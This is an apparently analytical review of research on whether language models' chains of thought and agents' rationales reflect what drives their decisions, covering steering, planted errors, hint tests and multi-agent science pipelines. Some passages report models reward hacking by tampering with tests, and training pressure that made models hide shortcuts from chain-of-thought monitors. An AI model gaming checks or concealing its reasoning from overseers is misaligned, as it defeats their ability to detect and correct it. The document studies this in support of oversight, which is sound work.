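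| Task | AUC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 |
| Judging whether behaviour is acceptable | 0.993 to 0.998 |
| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| Deducing an order from clues | 0.688 to 0.878 |

For the first two tasks, the activations almost always predicted the answer before the model had written any reasoning. This alone doesn't prove that the model had already decided, because the activations might contain information that correlates with the answer but plays no part in producing it.

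So Cox and colleagues added a multiple of $\mathbf{w}$ to the activations while the model wrote, a technique called steering. Steering often flipped correct answers, and did so more often than an equally large change in an unrelated direction. The reasoning sometimes changed to fit the new answer. One model, steered towards calling a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible, wrote that Messi is a basketball player. Another correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall but then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest".

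These two failures illustrate rationalisation well, but they weren't the usual outcome. GPT-5-mini classified the reasoning after successful flips in a random sample of 200 cases. It labelled 47 as false premises that supported the conclusion, 40 as true premises that didn't, and 108 as false premises that didn't support it either. The steering had partly broken the model's reasoning as well as redirecting it. Cox and colleagues also acknowledge that they kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so they may sometimes have pushed it directly towards the word "yes".

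They also ran simpler tests on the text. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed no more than 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer changed between 52% and 78% of answers on the anachronism task. Written reasoning hardly improved accuracy on that task for most of the models, which could spot an anachronism without it, but they often changed their answers when the text contradicted them. Testers would therefore have concluded that these models rely on their reasoning if they had only swapped in wrong reasoning, and the opposite if they had only deleted it.

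The deletion results probably understate how much the reasoning matters in general, because Cox and colleagues tested deletion only on questions the model had answered correctly. Those questions are more likely to be easy for it.

The larger doubt is whether these findings apply to current reasoning models. Cox and colleagues tested one, GPT-OSS-20B. Its activations before it began reasoning predicted the answer well only on the anachronisms task, and steering had almost no effect on any task. They suspect that such models make more of their decisions through the written reasoning, which would make that reasoning more informative. But the steering method may not work on this model, since it failed even on anachronisms, where the activations did predict the answer.

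### What does it mean to ignore a planted mistake?

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, inserted errors into the reasoning of an agent built on GPT-4o. Khanzadeh reversed the first step, let the agent continue from there, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet score how similar the new answer was to the original, from 0 to 1. The faithfulness score was

$$\phi = 1 - S(a, a^*)$$

where $a$ is the original answer, $a^*$ the answer after the change and $S$ their similarity. If the answer stayed nearly the same despite a substantial change to the reasoning, Khanzadeh recorded a violation. Violations occurred in 96% of scientific questions, 92% of general-knowledge questions and 20% of mathematical ones. In one case, the agent had to start from a denial that humans cause climate change, and its final answer was still 97% similar to the original.

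Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning is theatre and that the answers come from what the model learned in training. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 questions, but the overall violation rate of 77% comes from only 30 traces. The rates for the three subjects (96%, 92% and 20%) can't come from those same 30, because they would require at least 40 traces in total.

A bigger problem is that a good reasoner should also fail this test, because it should notice the planted error, correct it and reach the right conclusion. Khanzadeh reports that the agent often did this, identifying the contradiction in a later step and returning to its original view. If the later steps explain why the first one is wrong, and the answer follows from them, the chain of thought may accurately record how the agent reached its answer. It would still be scored as a violation, while an agent that accepted every planted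 error and followed it to an absurd conclusion would be scored as highly faithful.

Cox and colleagues describe the same conflict. If a model knows the right answer but its notes contain a mistake, its users probably want the right answer, even though it no longer follows from the text. This also makes the contrast between science and mathematics harder to interpret. The agent may have relied more on its written steps in mathematics, or it may have been worse at spotting a wrong number than a false claim about the climate.

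A stable answer would be more informative if the tester read the later steps and excluded runs where the model openly corrects the error. Demanding an answer immediately after the altered step would prevent a written correction, although the model could still correct the error internally. The best option would be to alter a premise that the model can't check, such as the melting point of a made-up compound. If changing that number from 80 °C to 300 °C didn't change a conclusion that supposedly rested on it, the model could hardly have been correcting the number from memory.

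### When the reasoning does the work

In Cox and colleagues' results, written reasoning mattered more on tasks that the models couldn't do as well without it. On the ordering puzzles, Gemma 2 9B got 65.4% right when it answered immediately and 89.6% when it reasoned first, and its activations before it reasoned predicted its answer less accurately. On anachronisms, it got 87.4% right without reasoning and 87.8% with it, and the activations predicted its answer almost perfectly.

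A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes its next word. If a problem needs more steps than this allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The written reasoning is then part of how the model reaches its answer, though it may still leave things out.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, tracked the influence of reasoning one step at a time. They stopped the model after each step, asked for an answer, and recorded the probability it gave to the answer it would eventually choose:

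$$c_i = P(A_f \mid P, r_1, \ldots, r_i)$$

Here $A_f$ is the eventual answer, $P$ the prompt and $r_1$ to $r_i$ the steps so far. If $c_i$ starts high and stays level, the model probably didn't need the reasoning to choose its answer. If $c_i$ climbs, the reasoning helped the model reach that answer.

The study tested eight models on questions about common sense, law-school logic and graduate-level science, among others. Models trained to copy the written reasoning of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 changed their first answer in 65% of cases, and their probabilities often jumped near the end of the reasoning. Ordinary chat models changed theirs in 25% of cases, and models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, did so in 24%. When models in this last group changed an answer, they were more likely than the chat models to be correcting a mistake. Probabilities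 that stay level throughout the reasoning don't prove rationalisation, since a model might weigh the alternatives and then confirm its first choice.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also planted hints, and found that whether the reasoning mentioned a hint did not always match whether the reasoning influenced the answer. In some of the copying models, the probability of the suggested answer climbed during the reasoning even when the hint went unmentioned, so the reasoning helped to produce the answer but omitted its source. On science questions, QwQ-32B, a model that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, mentioned the hint in its reasoning. But the probability of the suggested answer was already high before the reasoning began and barely moved, so the reasoning contributed little to the result. A tester who altered the text would have judged the first kind of reasoning faithful and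 the second unfaithful, while one who counted mentions of the hint would have concluded the opposite.

Incomplete reasoning can still help an observer. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger model for reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it earns a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests that check its code. GPT-4o caught much more reward hacking when it could read the stronger model's chain of thought than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs. The stronger model often wrote down its intention to cheat. The researchers leave open whether chains of thought are fully faithful, but this model's evidently contained information about its behaviour that its actions alone didn't reveal.

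This may not last. The argument from necessity assumes that models have to write to reason at length. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of written thoughts. A model that can do more of its reasoning internally has less need to write it down, so what it writes while solving the same puzzle might be less informative.

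### What training does to the text

Developers can also make written reasoning less informative by rewarding or penalising what it contains. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an example, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that had put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the decline in the first run.

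The 61% measures the drop in suspicious vocabulary, not in the number of shortcuts the model openly discussed. If shortcuts became 26% more common overall, the number it mentioned fell by only about a tenth, and the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. Most of the drop in vocabulary would then come from the model writing less about each shortcut. Anyone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have thought shortcuts were becoming less common.

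Training can make a model's stated reasons diverge from its behaviour even without such pressure. Young recounts that in Anthropic's hint study, reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, and they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Rewarding correct answers made their reasoning somewhat more faithful, but the improvement soon levelled off. Anthropic, like Google, has graded reasoning. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, includes among its subjects the fact that chains of thought were exposed to grading pressure "quite a lot".

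Some training data consists of rationalisation by design. Developers often have good answers but no record of the reasoning behind them, so they show a model the question and the answer and ask it to write the steps in between. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly the answer shapes such text. One of their measures compares the model's uncertainty about each next word with and without the answer in view:

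$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t=1}^{|R|}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $A$ the answer, $R$ the reasoning, $R_{<t}$ the part of the reasoning already written, and $H$ the uncertainty. A high value means that seeing the answer makes the reasoning much more predictable, word by word.

Peng and colleagues found that telling a model not to reveal the answer until the end removed some of the answer's words from the reasoning but made the text depend on the answer more. They suggest that a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it, much as people told not to think of something tend to think of it. They got better results with their own method, in which the model first writes an outline of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio" without the number, and then fills it in. Training on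 the resulting text improved performance by up to 10 points over training on text from models told to hide the answer.

This matters for any research system that chooses first and explains afterwards, as MASTER's output format requires. Telling its agents to write as if they hadn't yet chosen would probably make the explanations look more like real reasoning without making them so. Some models are also good at changing their written reasoning when told to. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all other current models on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models can control what they write in their chains of thought.

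### Choices with no right answer

Nearly all of these experiments use questions with a short list of options and a known answer. A research agent may have to choose the next catalyst from four reasonable metals, and it may choose differently each time. The hint test still works, because it requires only that the hint changes the choice, but it now needs more than one run with the hint and one without.

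Suppose a selector picks silver in 10 runs out of 100, and in 40 out of 100 after somebody adds a note saying that the head of the laboratory likes silver. The note accounts for about 30 of those 40 picks, though nobody can tell which 30. If 20 of the 40 rationales for silver cite the note, at most about two-thirds of the picks it caused had a rationale that mentioned it. The laboratory can estimate how often the selector's rationales leave out this influence, but it can't tell whether a particular rationale is faithful.

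The results of inserting errors are harder to interpret in research decisions. In the carbon dioxide problem, 3 moles can only lead to 132 g. But if a tester changes "copper holds carbon monoxide moderately" to "copper holds carbon monoxide too tightly", copper may still be the best choice because it is cheap and the other three metals have worse faults. An unchanged choice could then mean that the selector ignored the sentence or that it gave the sentence a sensible amount of weight. To tell which, a tester would have to vary the severity of the fault and see whether the selector ever stops choosing copper. Research suits this test better than textbook questions in one way, because the model often can't correct premises about a new material from memory.

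Another test works even when nobody knows the correct answer. Cox and colleagues describe work by Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), who asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. The models were systematically biased towards one answer, and their reasoning justified whatever the bias produced. A laboratory could ask its selector whether copper is a better candidate than zinc, and separately whether zinc is better than copper. If the selector often answers yes to both, with a chemical argument each time, something other than the chemistry is affecting its answers.

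A tester could feasibly read a choice among four metals from a model's activations. A hypothesis in the model's own words would be much harder to read, because it doesn't fall into one of a few categories whose activations the tester can average. The method also requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on hosted models.

The necessity argument suggests that a scientific rationale deserves more trust when the model needs to write it to reach the answer. A model that can name gold immediately, as MASTER's agent perhaps could, doesn't need the paragraph of reasoning that follows. Identifying an unknown compound from several spectra is more like the ordering puzzles. If an agent fails without writing out the possible fragments and masses, those notes are probably part of how it finds the structure. They could still omit a file name in the prompt that revealed the compound.

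## When one agent passes reasons to another, do the reasons change the decision?

In a multi-agent pipeline, a written reason can affect the decision even if the agent that wrote it chose for a different reason. Suppose the proposer suggests copper because copper comes first in its list, then writes that copper holds carbon monoxide neither too tightly nor too loosely. The selector receives only the text, and if the sentence about carbon monoxide leads it to pick copper, that sentence is a cause of the pipeline's decision. The reason in the run log would then help explain why the laboratory tested copper, but not why the proposer suggested it.

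Messages are also easier to test than private reasoning, which outsiders can rarely read, let alone edit. Researchers who run their own scaffold can rewrite a message, leave the rest of the second agent's prompt unchanged, and call that agent again to see whether its decision changes. The result applies only to the agent that reads the message and doesn't show whether the agent that wrote it gave its actual reasons.

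### Editing the message

Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, ran this experiment on 400 questions that require combining facts from several passages, such as where the director of a certain film was born. The questions came from three datasets, with 200 from MuSiQue and 100 each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. One call to a DeepSeek model, the reasoner, proposed an answer and wrote a rationale. A second call, the verifier, read the passages, the proposed answer and the rationale, then returned a final answer and a support judgment, a yes or no on whether the evidence supported the answer.

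For each question, Zhang and Wu kept the passages and the proposed answer fixed and tried five versions of the rationale:

- no rationale
- the reasoner's original
- a paraphrase with the same meaning
- a version with a wrong name, date, place or relation (one moved Fiorello La Guardia's time as mayor from New York to Chicago)
- a version that pointed to a different answer

A language model wrote the altered versions. People who checked samples judged 42 of 48 corruptions valid and 43 of 50 paraphrases acceptable.

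Zhang and Wu measured how often each version changed the verifier's two outputs:

$$\text{answer sensitivity} = \frac{\text{questions where } a_c \neq a_0}{\text{all questions}}, \qquad \text{support sensitivity} = \frac{\text{questions where } s_c \neq s_0}{\text{all questions}}$$

Here $a_0$ and $s_0$ are the verifier's final answer and support judgment with the original rationale, and $a_c$ and $s_c$ are its final answer and support judgment with version $c$.

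They also used two prompts. In the neutral prompt, they asked the verifier only whether the evidence supported the answer, and in the checking prompt they also told it to check the rationale against the evidence. The table gives the range across the three datasets.

| Change to the original rationale | Support judgment changed (neutral prompt) | Support judgment changed (checking prompt) | Final answer changed (checking prompt) |
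|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | – | 3–14% | 1–3% |
| Paraphrased | 0–2.5% | 1–4% | 0–1% |
| Wrong name, date, place or relation | 10–17.5% | 34–55% | 2–15% |
| Points to a different answer | 14–22% | 35–51% | 9–30% |

When Zhang and Wu reran the verifier on identical inputs, its support judgment changed on 1.5% of questions and the final answer on 0.75%. Corrupting the rationales clearly changed more results than rerunning did, but paraphrasing them did not. The verifier therefore responded to what the rationale claimed and hardly at all to its wording.

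### Did the verifier need the rationale?

The original rationales did nothing for accuracy. With them, the verifier answered 249 of the 400 questions correctly, and without them 250.

Despite that near tie, the rationales did affect some individual judgments. On MuSiQue, removing the rationale changed the support judgment on 28 of 200 questions, compared with about six when nothing was removed. The changes went in both directions and almost cancelled out, so the overall share of supported answers moved by only one percentage point.

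The larger figures under the checking prompt don't mean that false rationales misled the verifier more often. A verifier with instructions to check the rationale ought to object when it finds a mistake. On HotpotQA, Zhang and Wu asked for separate judgments of the answer, the rationale and the whole output. When the rationale contained a wrong name or other detail, the verifier still considered the answer supported in 90% of cases, but it accepted the rationale in only 12% and the whole output in 12%. Its overall verdict was mostly a verdict on the rationale. (Zhang and Wu call a rationale faithful if it agrees with the evidence. That is a form of correctness, and it doesn't show how the reasoner reached its answer.)

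Whether this is desirable depends on how the verdict is used. A journal might reasonably reject a true conclusion that rests on a false argument, but a laboratory would be worse off if it discarded a good catalyst because of an error in the paragraph recommending it. A human audit of 42 valid corruptions found that the verifier rejected a correct answer because of the corrupted rationale in 13 cases. In 16 others it accepted the output despite the corruption, which Zhang and Wu call overtrust.

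Zhang and Wu also had a person judge 50 outputs without seeing the verifier's verdicts. The person agreed with the verifier on 19 of 20 corrupted outputs it had rejected, but considered 9 of 10 corrupted outputs it had accepted unsupported or unclear. Zhang and Wu deliberately chose informative cases for this audit, so it can't show how often the verifier makes such errors in general. Some of the acceptances are defensible. In one case, the corrupted rationale put Universal Music Group's headquarters in New York instead of Santa Monica, but the passages still supported the answer, so a verifier that checks only the answer would be right to accept it.

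Final answers changed less than support judgments partly because the verifier had a proposed answer to copy. When Zhang and Wu withheld that answer on HotpotQA, corrupted rationales changed 13–22% of final answers, compared with 2–9% when the verifier could see it. Support judgments still changed more, at 50–60%. The original rationale also became slightly more useful, raising accuracy from 64% to 68%.

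In many research pipelines, a critic decides which hypotheses go forward by judging whether the evidence supports them. Zhang and Wu ran a smaller test on SciFact, where the task is to say whether evidence supports or refutes a scientific claim. Corrupted rationales changed the verifier's label in 34% to 45% of cases. A research critic's task is probably closer to this one than to looking up a birthplace.

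### The reader matters as much as the message

The same corrupted rationales affected some verifier models much more than others. On HotpotQA, they changed 75–77% of support judgments with a Qwen model as the verifier, 34–35% with the main DeepSeek model and 28% with Claude Haiku 4.5. With the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, they changed only 2–8%.

DeepSeek-R1 may have used the passages to judge whether the answer was right and ignored the rationale, or it may have read the rationale, noticed the mistake and discounted it. Khanzadeh's planted errors leave the same ambiguity. Either way, the log would show a rationale followed by a verdict, and a reader could easily assume that the first led to the second. One reasoning model tested on 100 questions is weak evidence, but if other reasoning models behave the same way, the messages in a log will become a worse guide to the decision as models improve.

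On harder questions, however, a wrong detail changed the verifier's support judgment more often. In MuSiQue, the judgment changed on 37.5% of questions that required two facts and 48.5% of those that required four. A longer argument is harder to reconstruct, so the verifier may depend more on the one it receives.

These questions are all unlike choosing the next experiment, because the passages contain the answer and a verifier can find it without help. A selector deciding which untested metal will work best has no such passage to check, so it might rely more on another agent's argument or on preferences from its training. The arbitrator in MASTER's peer-review design had two agents' arguments to compare but produced no discernible gain. Nobody edited those arguments to see whether its picks would change, so the result doesn't show whether the arguments affected them.

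### Co-Scientist's tournament

Google's Co-Scientist uses agents' criticisms on a much larger scale. The system, described in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), takes a research goal in plain language and returns a ranked list of hypotheses. All its agents run on Google's Gemini models.

A Generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate among experts. A Reflection agent reviews them, first without tools, to reject obvious failures, and then with a literature search. A Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs. An Evolution agent writes new ones by combining, simplifying or departing from the top-ranked ones, and these compete with the originals. A Proximity agent identifies similar hypotheses, which the Ranking agent is more likely to compare with each other. A Meta-review agent summarises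 recurring criticisms, and the scaffold adds this summary to the other agents' prompts. A Supervisor agent decides how much computing each task gets.

For the top-ranked hypotheses, each match is a simulated scientific debate over several turns, after which the Ranking agent names a winner. Lower-ranked hypotheses get a single, shorter comparison. The results feed into Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. Every hypothesis starts at 1,200. If hypothesis A has rating $R_A$ and its opponent B has $R_B$, the expected score for A is

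$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

and after the match its rating becomes

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets how far one match can move a rating.

An upset moves the ratings more than an expected result does. Suppose a new hypothesis rated 1,200 meets an established one rated 1,400, and assume that $K$ is 32, a familiar value from chess. The new hypothesis has an expected score of $1/(1+10^{0.5})$, or about 0.24. If it wins, it gains $32 \times 0.76$, or about 24 points, rising to 1,224 while its opponent drops to 1,376. If it loses, it drops only about 8 points, to 1,192.

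The Elo calculation doesn't include the reasons for a win, so a hypothesis gains the same number of points for beating an opponent on novelty as for beating it on testability. One hypothesis might beat a second on novelty, the second might beat a third on testability, and the third might beat the first on correctness. Elo would still put all three in a single ranking, which would depend on which pairs were compared and when.

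Anyone with the match results can recompute the ratings exactly, so the only uncertain part is why the Ranking agent chose each winner. The Ranking agent simulates the debates, which look like exchanges between agents, and also delivers the verdicts. Each transcript is therefore closer to one model's chain of thought than to a message from an independent critic, and it may be unfaithful in the same ways.

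Gottweis and colleagues tested some of these components by removing them. Asking the Ranking agent for a debate instead of a simple comparison made its rankings of high-quality hypotheses more accurate. It also reduced positional bias, the tendency to favour a hypothesis because of where it appears in the prompt. So the debate format affects verdicts, though the test doesn't show which arguments matter. The bias also shows that a verdict can depend on a hypothesis's position in the prompt, a factor that would not appear in a scientific debate.

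The Reflection agent's reviews depend on what it reads. It gave already published ideas an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without a search tool and 2.38 with one.

The Meta-review summary is a real message between agents, and removing it is a cruder version of Zhang and Wu's test. On a dataset built by Gottweis and colleagues, the summary improved the reviewers' ability to tell correct from incorrect solutions, raising the AUC from 0.521 to 0.597. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the AUC rose only from 0.629 to 0.634. The summary may well have changed individual reviews on GPQA too, but it barely improved their accuracy.

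### Is this black-box search over sentences?

Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, argues that Co-Scientist does black-box optimisation. The candidates are sentences instead of temperatures or metals, and a language model judges and scores them. Many of the new candidates are variations on the winners, as in evolutionary search. Murphy objects that the system never calculates how probable each hypothesis is or how well it fits a set of measurements, and that it has no step for choosing the experiment that would best distinguish between competing hypotheses.

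Murphy's own system, also called Model Discovery Agent, uses a language model only to propose hypotheses, which take the form of equations or small programs. Numerical methods fit each one to the data and give it a weight:

$$p(m \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto e^{-\text{BIC}_m/2}$$

Here $m$ is a candidate model, $\mathcal{D}$ is the data, and BIC is a score that rises with poor fit and with extra parameters. If one equation's BIC is 6 points lower than another's, it gets about 20 times the weight. A scientist can repeat this calculation to see why the system preferred that equation, but it remains unclear why the language model proposed it.

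If Murphy is right about Co-Scientist, its ranking is harder to explain than a Bayesian optimiser's. People can inspect the optimiser's formula, but the tournament's scoring rule is whatever happens inside Gemini when it compares two paragraphs. Gemini also scores the hypotheses before any experiment has tested them. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) raises a similar concern, that search by language models alone can produce valid candidates without reliably identifying which ones are worth an expensive test.

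Evidence that the judge's preferences match those of scientists is limited. Across 203 research goals, Elo ratings rose as Co-Scientist spent more time computing, but this shows only that the judge preferred the later hypotheses. Experts also ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three other models on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, but random ranking would give each system an expected average of 2.5. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that they need larger studies before drawing reliable conclusions.

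Defenders of Co-Scientist can reply that its tournament leaves criticisms that people can read, whereas a black-box search leaves only scores. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says that research agents "cannot act as black boxes that simply output answers" and must expose their reasoning. The criticisms also reflect more than the judge's taste, since Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) reports that the system spends most of its computation verifying hypotheses, including by checking claims against scientific literature and data.

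Gottweis and colleagues give the example of an objection that a proposed drug for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nervous system, may not pass from the blood into the brain. A neurologist can check this objection even if it never made the drug lose a match. Written reasons can also influence the people who use the system. In a leukaemia project, oncologists reviewed 30 of Co-Scientist's top-ranked proposals and chose five drugs for laboratory tests. The researchers say they chose the cell lines for those tests based partly on Co-Scientist's rationale.

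This is a good defence of keeping the criticisms, but it doesn't answer Murphy's point about the ranking, because an objection can be true, useful and easy to check without having affected a hypothesis's rank. The reply is stronger against the claim that the whole system is black-box search. An evolutionary algorithm receives only a candidate's score, while Co-Scientist's agents can also read what was wrong with the candidate and try to fix it. That difference matters only if the written criticism changes what the agents propose next.

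### Does written feedback improve the next hypothesis?

In *HypoEvolve*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simplified version of Co-Scientist that they built using GPT-5.4 mini. For each type of cancer, the system had to choose one of 61 existing drugs as a possible treatment and explain how it might work. The researchers ran one version in which the agent that generated hypotheses received feedback on earlier ones, and another in which it did not.

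They scored the chosen drugs against two databases that the agents had not used when choosing. The DepMap score measures how much more the given cancer's cells depend on the drug's target gene than cancer cells usually do. The Open Targets score measures the strength of existing evidence linking the target to the disease.

| Comparison | Change in DepMap score | Change in Open Targets score |
|---|---|---|
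| Feedback supplied instead of withheld | −0.017 | −0.010 |
| Version without feedback run a second time | +0.012 | +0.028 |
| HypoEvolve: parents chosen by the judge's ranking instead of at random | +0.090 | +0.156 |

Feedback made no more difference than running the same system again. The simplified Co-Scientist made 288 model calls per run, but its DepMap score was within 0.007 of a single call's 0.039.

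The last row comes from HypoEvolve, Liu and colleagues' own system, in which a model judge compares hypotheses and those it ranks higher are more likely to become parents of the next generation. When they chose the parents at random instead, the final hypotheses scored worse, so the judge's rankings helped the search. The written feedback, tested in a different scaffold, had no detectable benefit. We would expect this pattern if these systems work as black-box search, but nobody has run both tests in the same scaffold.

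Feedback may still be useful in Google's system. The simplified version used a small model, considered 15 candidates per run and chose from a fixed list of drugs, so criticism had little chance of leading to a new idea. Liu and colleagues also compared the quality of the final choices, not how often those choices changed. Feedback might have changed the chosen drug in many runs without improving the average quality, just as the original rationales changed support judgments on MuSiQue in both directions. Counting how often the drug changed after feedback, and comparing that with how often it changes between repeated runs, would show whether feedback affected the decision.

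Debating agents might beat a single agent simply because they make more attempts, so the natural comparison is a vote among agents that never see each other's work. Liu and colleagues included both methods among their baselines. Choosing by agreement among 40 independent answers did worse than a single answer on both measures. Debate, in which agents criticised and revised hypotheses over 17 model calls, did worse than Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning and drops the weaker ones. But the methods used different numbers of calls, so these results can't isolate the effect of discussion.

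A cleaner experiment would record every agent's choice before the debate, count the votes, and compare the winner with the choice after the debate. Even if the winner changed, the arguments might not have caused the change. Zhang and Wu cite research on debates in which agents agree too readily, and an agent might switch to copper just because the other two had picked it. To check, the tester could show some agents the others' choices without their arguments. If just as many of them switched to copper, the arguments probably had little effect.

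## Do experimental results drive the next choice of experiment?

Agents receive laboratory results as well as criticism from other agents, and they often cite those results in their rationales. For example, an agent may propose testing related genes because one gene had an effect. If the results drive the next choice, changing them should change what the agent picks.

### BioDiscoveryAgent's reflections

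BioDiscoveryAgent looks for genes that produce a chosen effect when a laboratory switches them off, such as a change in immune cells' production of interleukin-2, a signalling protein. Before each round, the system gives a language model a description of the problem and all the results so far, and the model chooses the next batch of genes. The system has no surrogate model or acquisition function, so there is no formula to explain the batch. The model writes a reflection and a research plan before it lists the genes, so these could influence its choices.

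*BioDiscoveryAgent* (2024) contrasts the agent with "entirely black-box" methods and calls its decision-making "fully transparent at every stage". The conference abstract by Roohani and colleagues (2025) calls the agent "interpretable at every stage". A workshop abstract makes the weaker claim that the agent can generate "explainable rationales" while it selects genes, which anyone can confirm by reading the output. The decision-making is transparent only if the agent's reflection and plan show what determined its list of genes. If a reflection discusses the previous round's results, those results should have affected the list.

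### Shuffling the results

A permuted-feedback control tests this by giving the agent false results. Suppose a laboratory switches off 100 genes and eight are hits, meaning that switching them off has the effect being studied. The scaffold reports eight hits to the agent but chooses at random which genes to name. The prompt still contains the same genes and number of hits, so only the link between each gene and its result is lost. An agent that learns from the results should then find fewer hits in later rounds, while one that relies on its training should do about as well as before.

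Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, ran this control on BioDiscoveryAgent without its external tools. They used five datasets with measurements for more than 18,000 genes each, so they could look up a result instead of doing the experiment. The agent picked 128 genes in each of five rounds. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model, it found these numbers of hits, averaged over five runs:

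| Dataset | Genes chosen at random | Agent with true results | Agent with shuffled results |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 23.8 | 59.4 | 57.6 |
| IFNG | 26.0 | 78.8 | 79.4 |
| Carnevale | 35.0 | 43.8 | 42.0 |
| Sanchez | 32.2 | 31.6 | 33.8 |
| Sanchez Down | 34.6 | 51.8 | 57.6 |

Across the five datasets, the agent averaged 53.1 hits with true results and 54.1 with shuffled ones. Two smaller open-weight models also did slightly better on average with shuffled results. Gupta and colleagues conclude that these agents are insensitive to experimental feedback and choose genes mainly from prior knowledge.

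The IL2 dataset supports them best. The agent found more than twice as many hits there as random choice, so it evidently knew some relevant biology. The results also contained a pattern it could have used. A Gaussian process, which had to learn from the results, found 147.8 hits using numerical descriptions of the genes taken from a much smaller language model. On the Sanchez dataset, the agent did no better than random choice even with true results, so shuffling them could not have made its performance much worse. BioDiscoveryAgent's developers had reported 60.7 hits on that dataset, which Gupta and colleagues couldn't reproduce, possibly because the model had changed.

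Gupta and colleagues compared the number of hits but not which genes the agent chose. Shuffled results might have led the agent to choose different genes that were just as likely to be hits. In that case the results would have affected its choices without improving them, and "insensitive" would be too strong.

Either way, the finding weakens the case for trusting the reflections. An agent given shuffled results still has to write a reflection, but can only discuss false hits. It might explain that one gene's success points to a particular pathway, and then find hits just as well as an agent whose explanation rests on real data. Someone reading the reflections from a run with real results would see a plausible and perhaps correct account of learning from experiments, even though the experiments hadn't made the agent any better at finding hits.

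Gupta and colleagues also compared agents with and without written explanations using their own method, LLMNN, in which the language model names five genes as starting points and a program fills the batch with similar genes. With Llama 3.1 8B, asking for a reflection and plan increased hits on all five datasets. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the version that gave only the list did better on all five, averaging 90.7 hits against 83.2, so the reflection didn't improve the stronger model's search and may have worsened it. This fits the pattern in Cox and colleagues' puzzles, where writing helped most when a model was less able to do the task without it.

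### A newer model uses the results

Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a newer model in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (2026). Their data came from Cell Painting, a method in which researchers stain cells and measure thousands of features of their appearance. The agent had to find genes whose loss changes one feature, such as the brightness of a stain in the nucleus. In each of ten rounds, it chose 100 genes to test from about 8,000.

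Wainrib and colleagues ran 800 campaigns, with ten repeats for each combination of ten features and eight conditions. Some agents saw every earlier result, and others saw only which genes they had already tested. In the shuffled condition, the researchers reassigned the hits at random within each batch. The table shows the average number of hits per campaign.

| What the agent received | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
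|---|---|---|
| No results | 20.1 | 20.4 |
| Shuffled results | – | 18.4 |
| True results | 21.8 | 29.3 |

Random choice found 11.0 hits. Without results, the two models did about equally well, so the newer one, Sonnet 4.6, had no obvious advantage in prior knowledge. When given true results, Sonnet 4.6 found almost nine more hits. Sonnet 4.5 found only 1.7 more, an increase that could easily be chance.

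Sonnet 4.6 did better with true results than with shuffled ones on all ten features. On the two features where hits were rarest, it found 31% and 41% fewer hits with shuffled results than with no results. Wainrib and colleagues suggest that it wasted tests on genes related to false hits. Shuffled results wouldn't have had this effect if the agent had chosen its tests from memory and only written about the results.

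Wainrib and colleagues think Gupta and colleagues missed the effect because they used older models, ran fewer repeats and worked with data in which related genes behave alike less often. The two teams also used different scaffolds, and the second team's scaffold matters a good deal.

### What a gene's rationale leaves out

When the model named a gene that wasn't available for testing, the scaffold replaced it with a random one. In a typical Sonnet 4.5 campaign with true results, random genes filled 39–50% of the slots. The unavailable genes were real and came from sensible families, such as MED18, which is part of a protein complex that helps cells read their genes. Unavailable genes rose from none in the first round to about 60% by the sixth. Someone who read only the model's reasoning could find a good argument for testing MED18 and never learn that the laboratory had tested a random gene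 instead.

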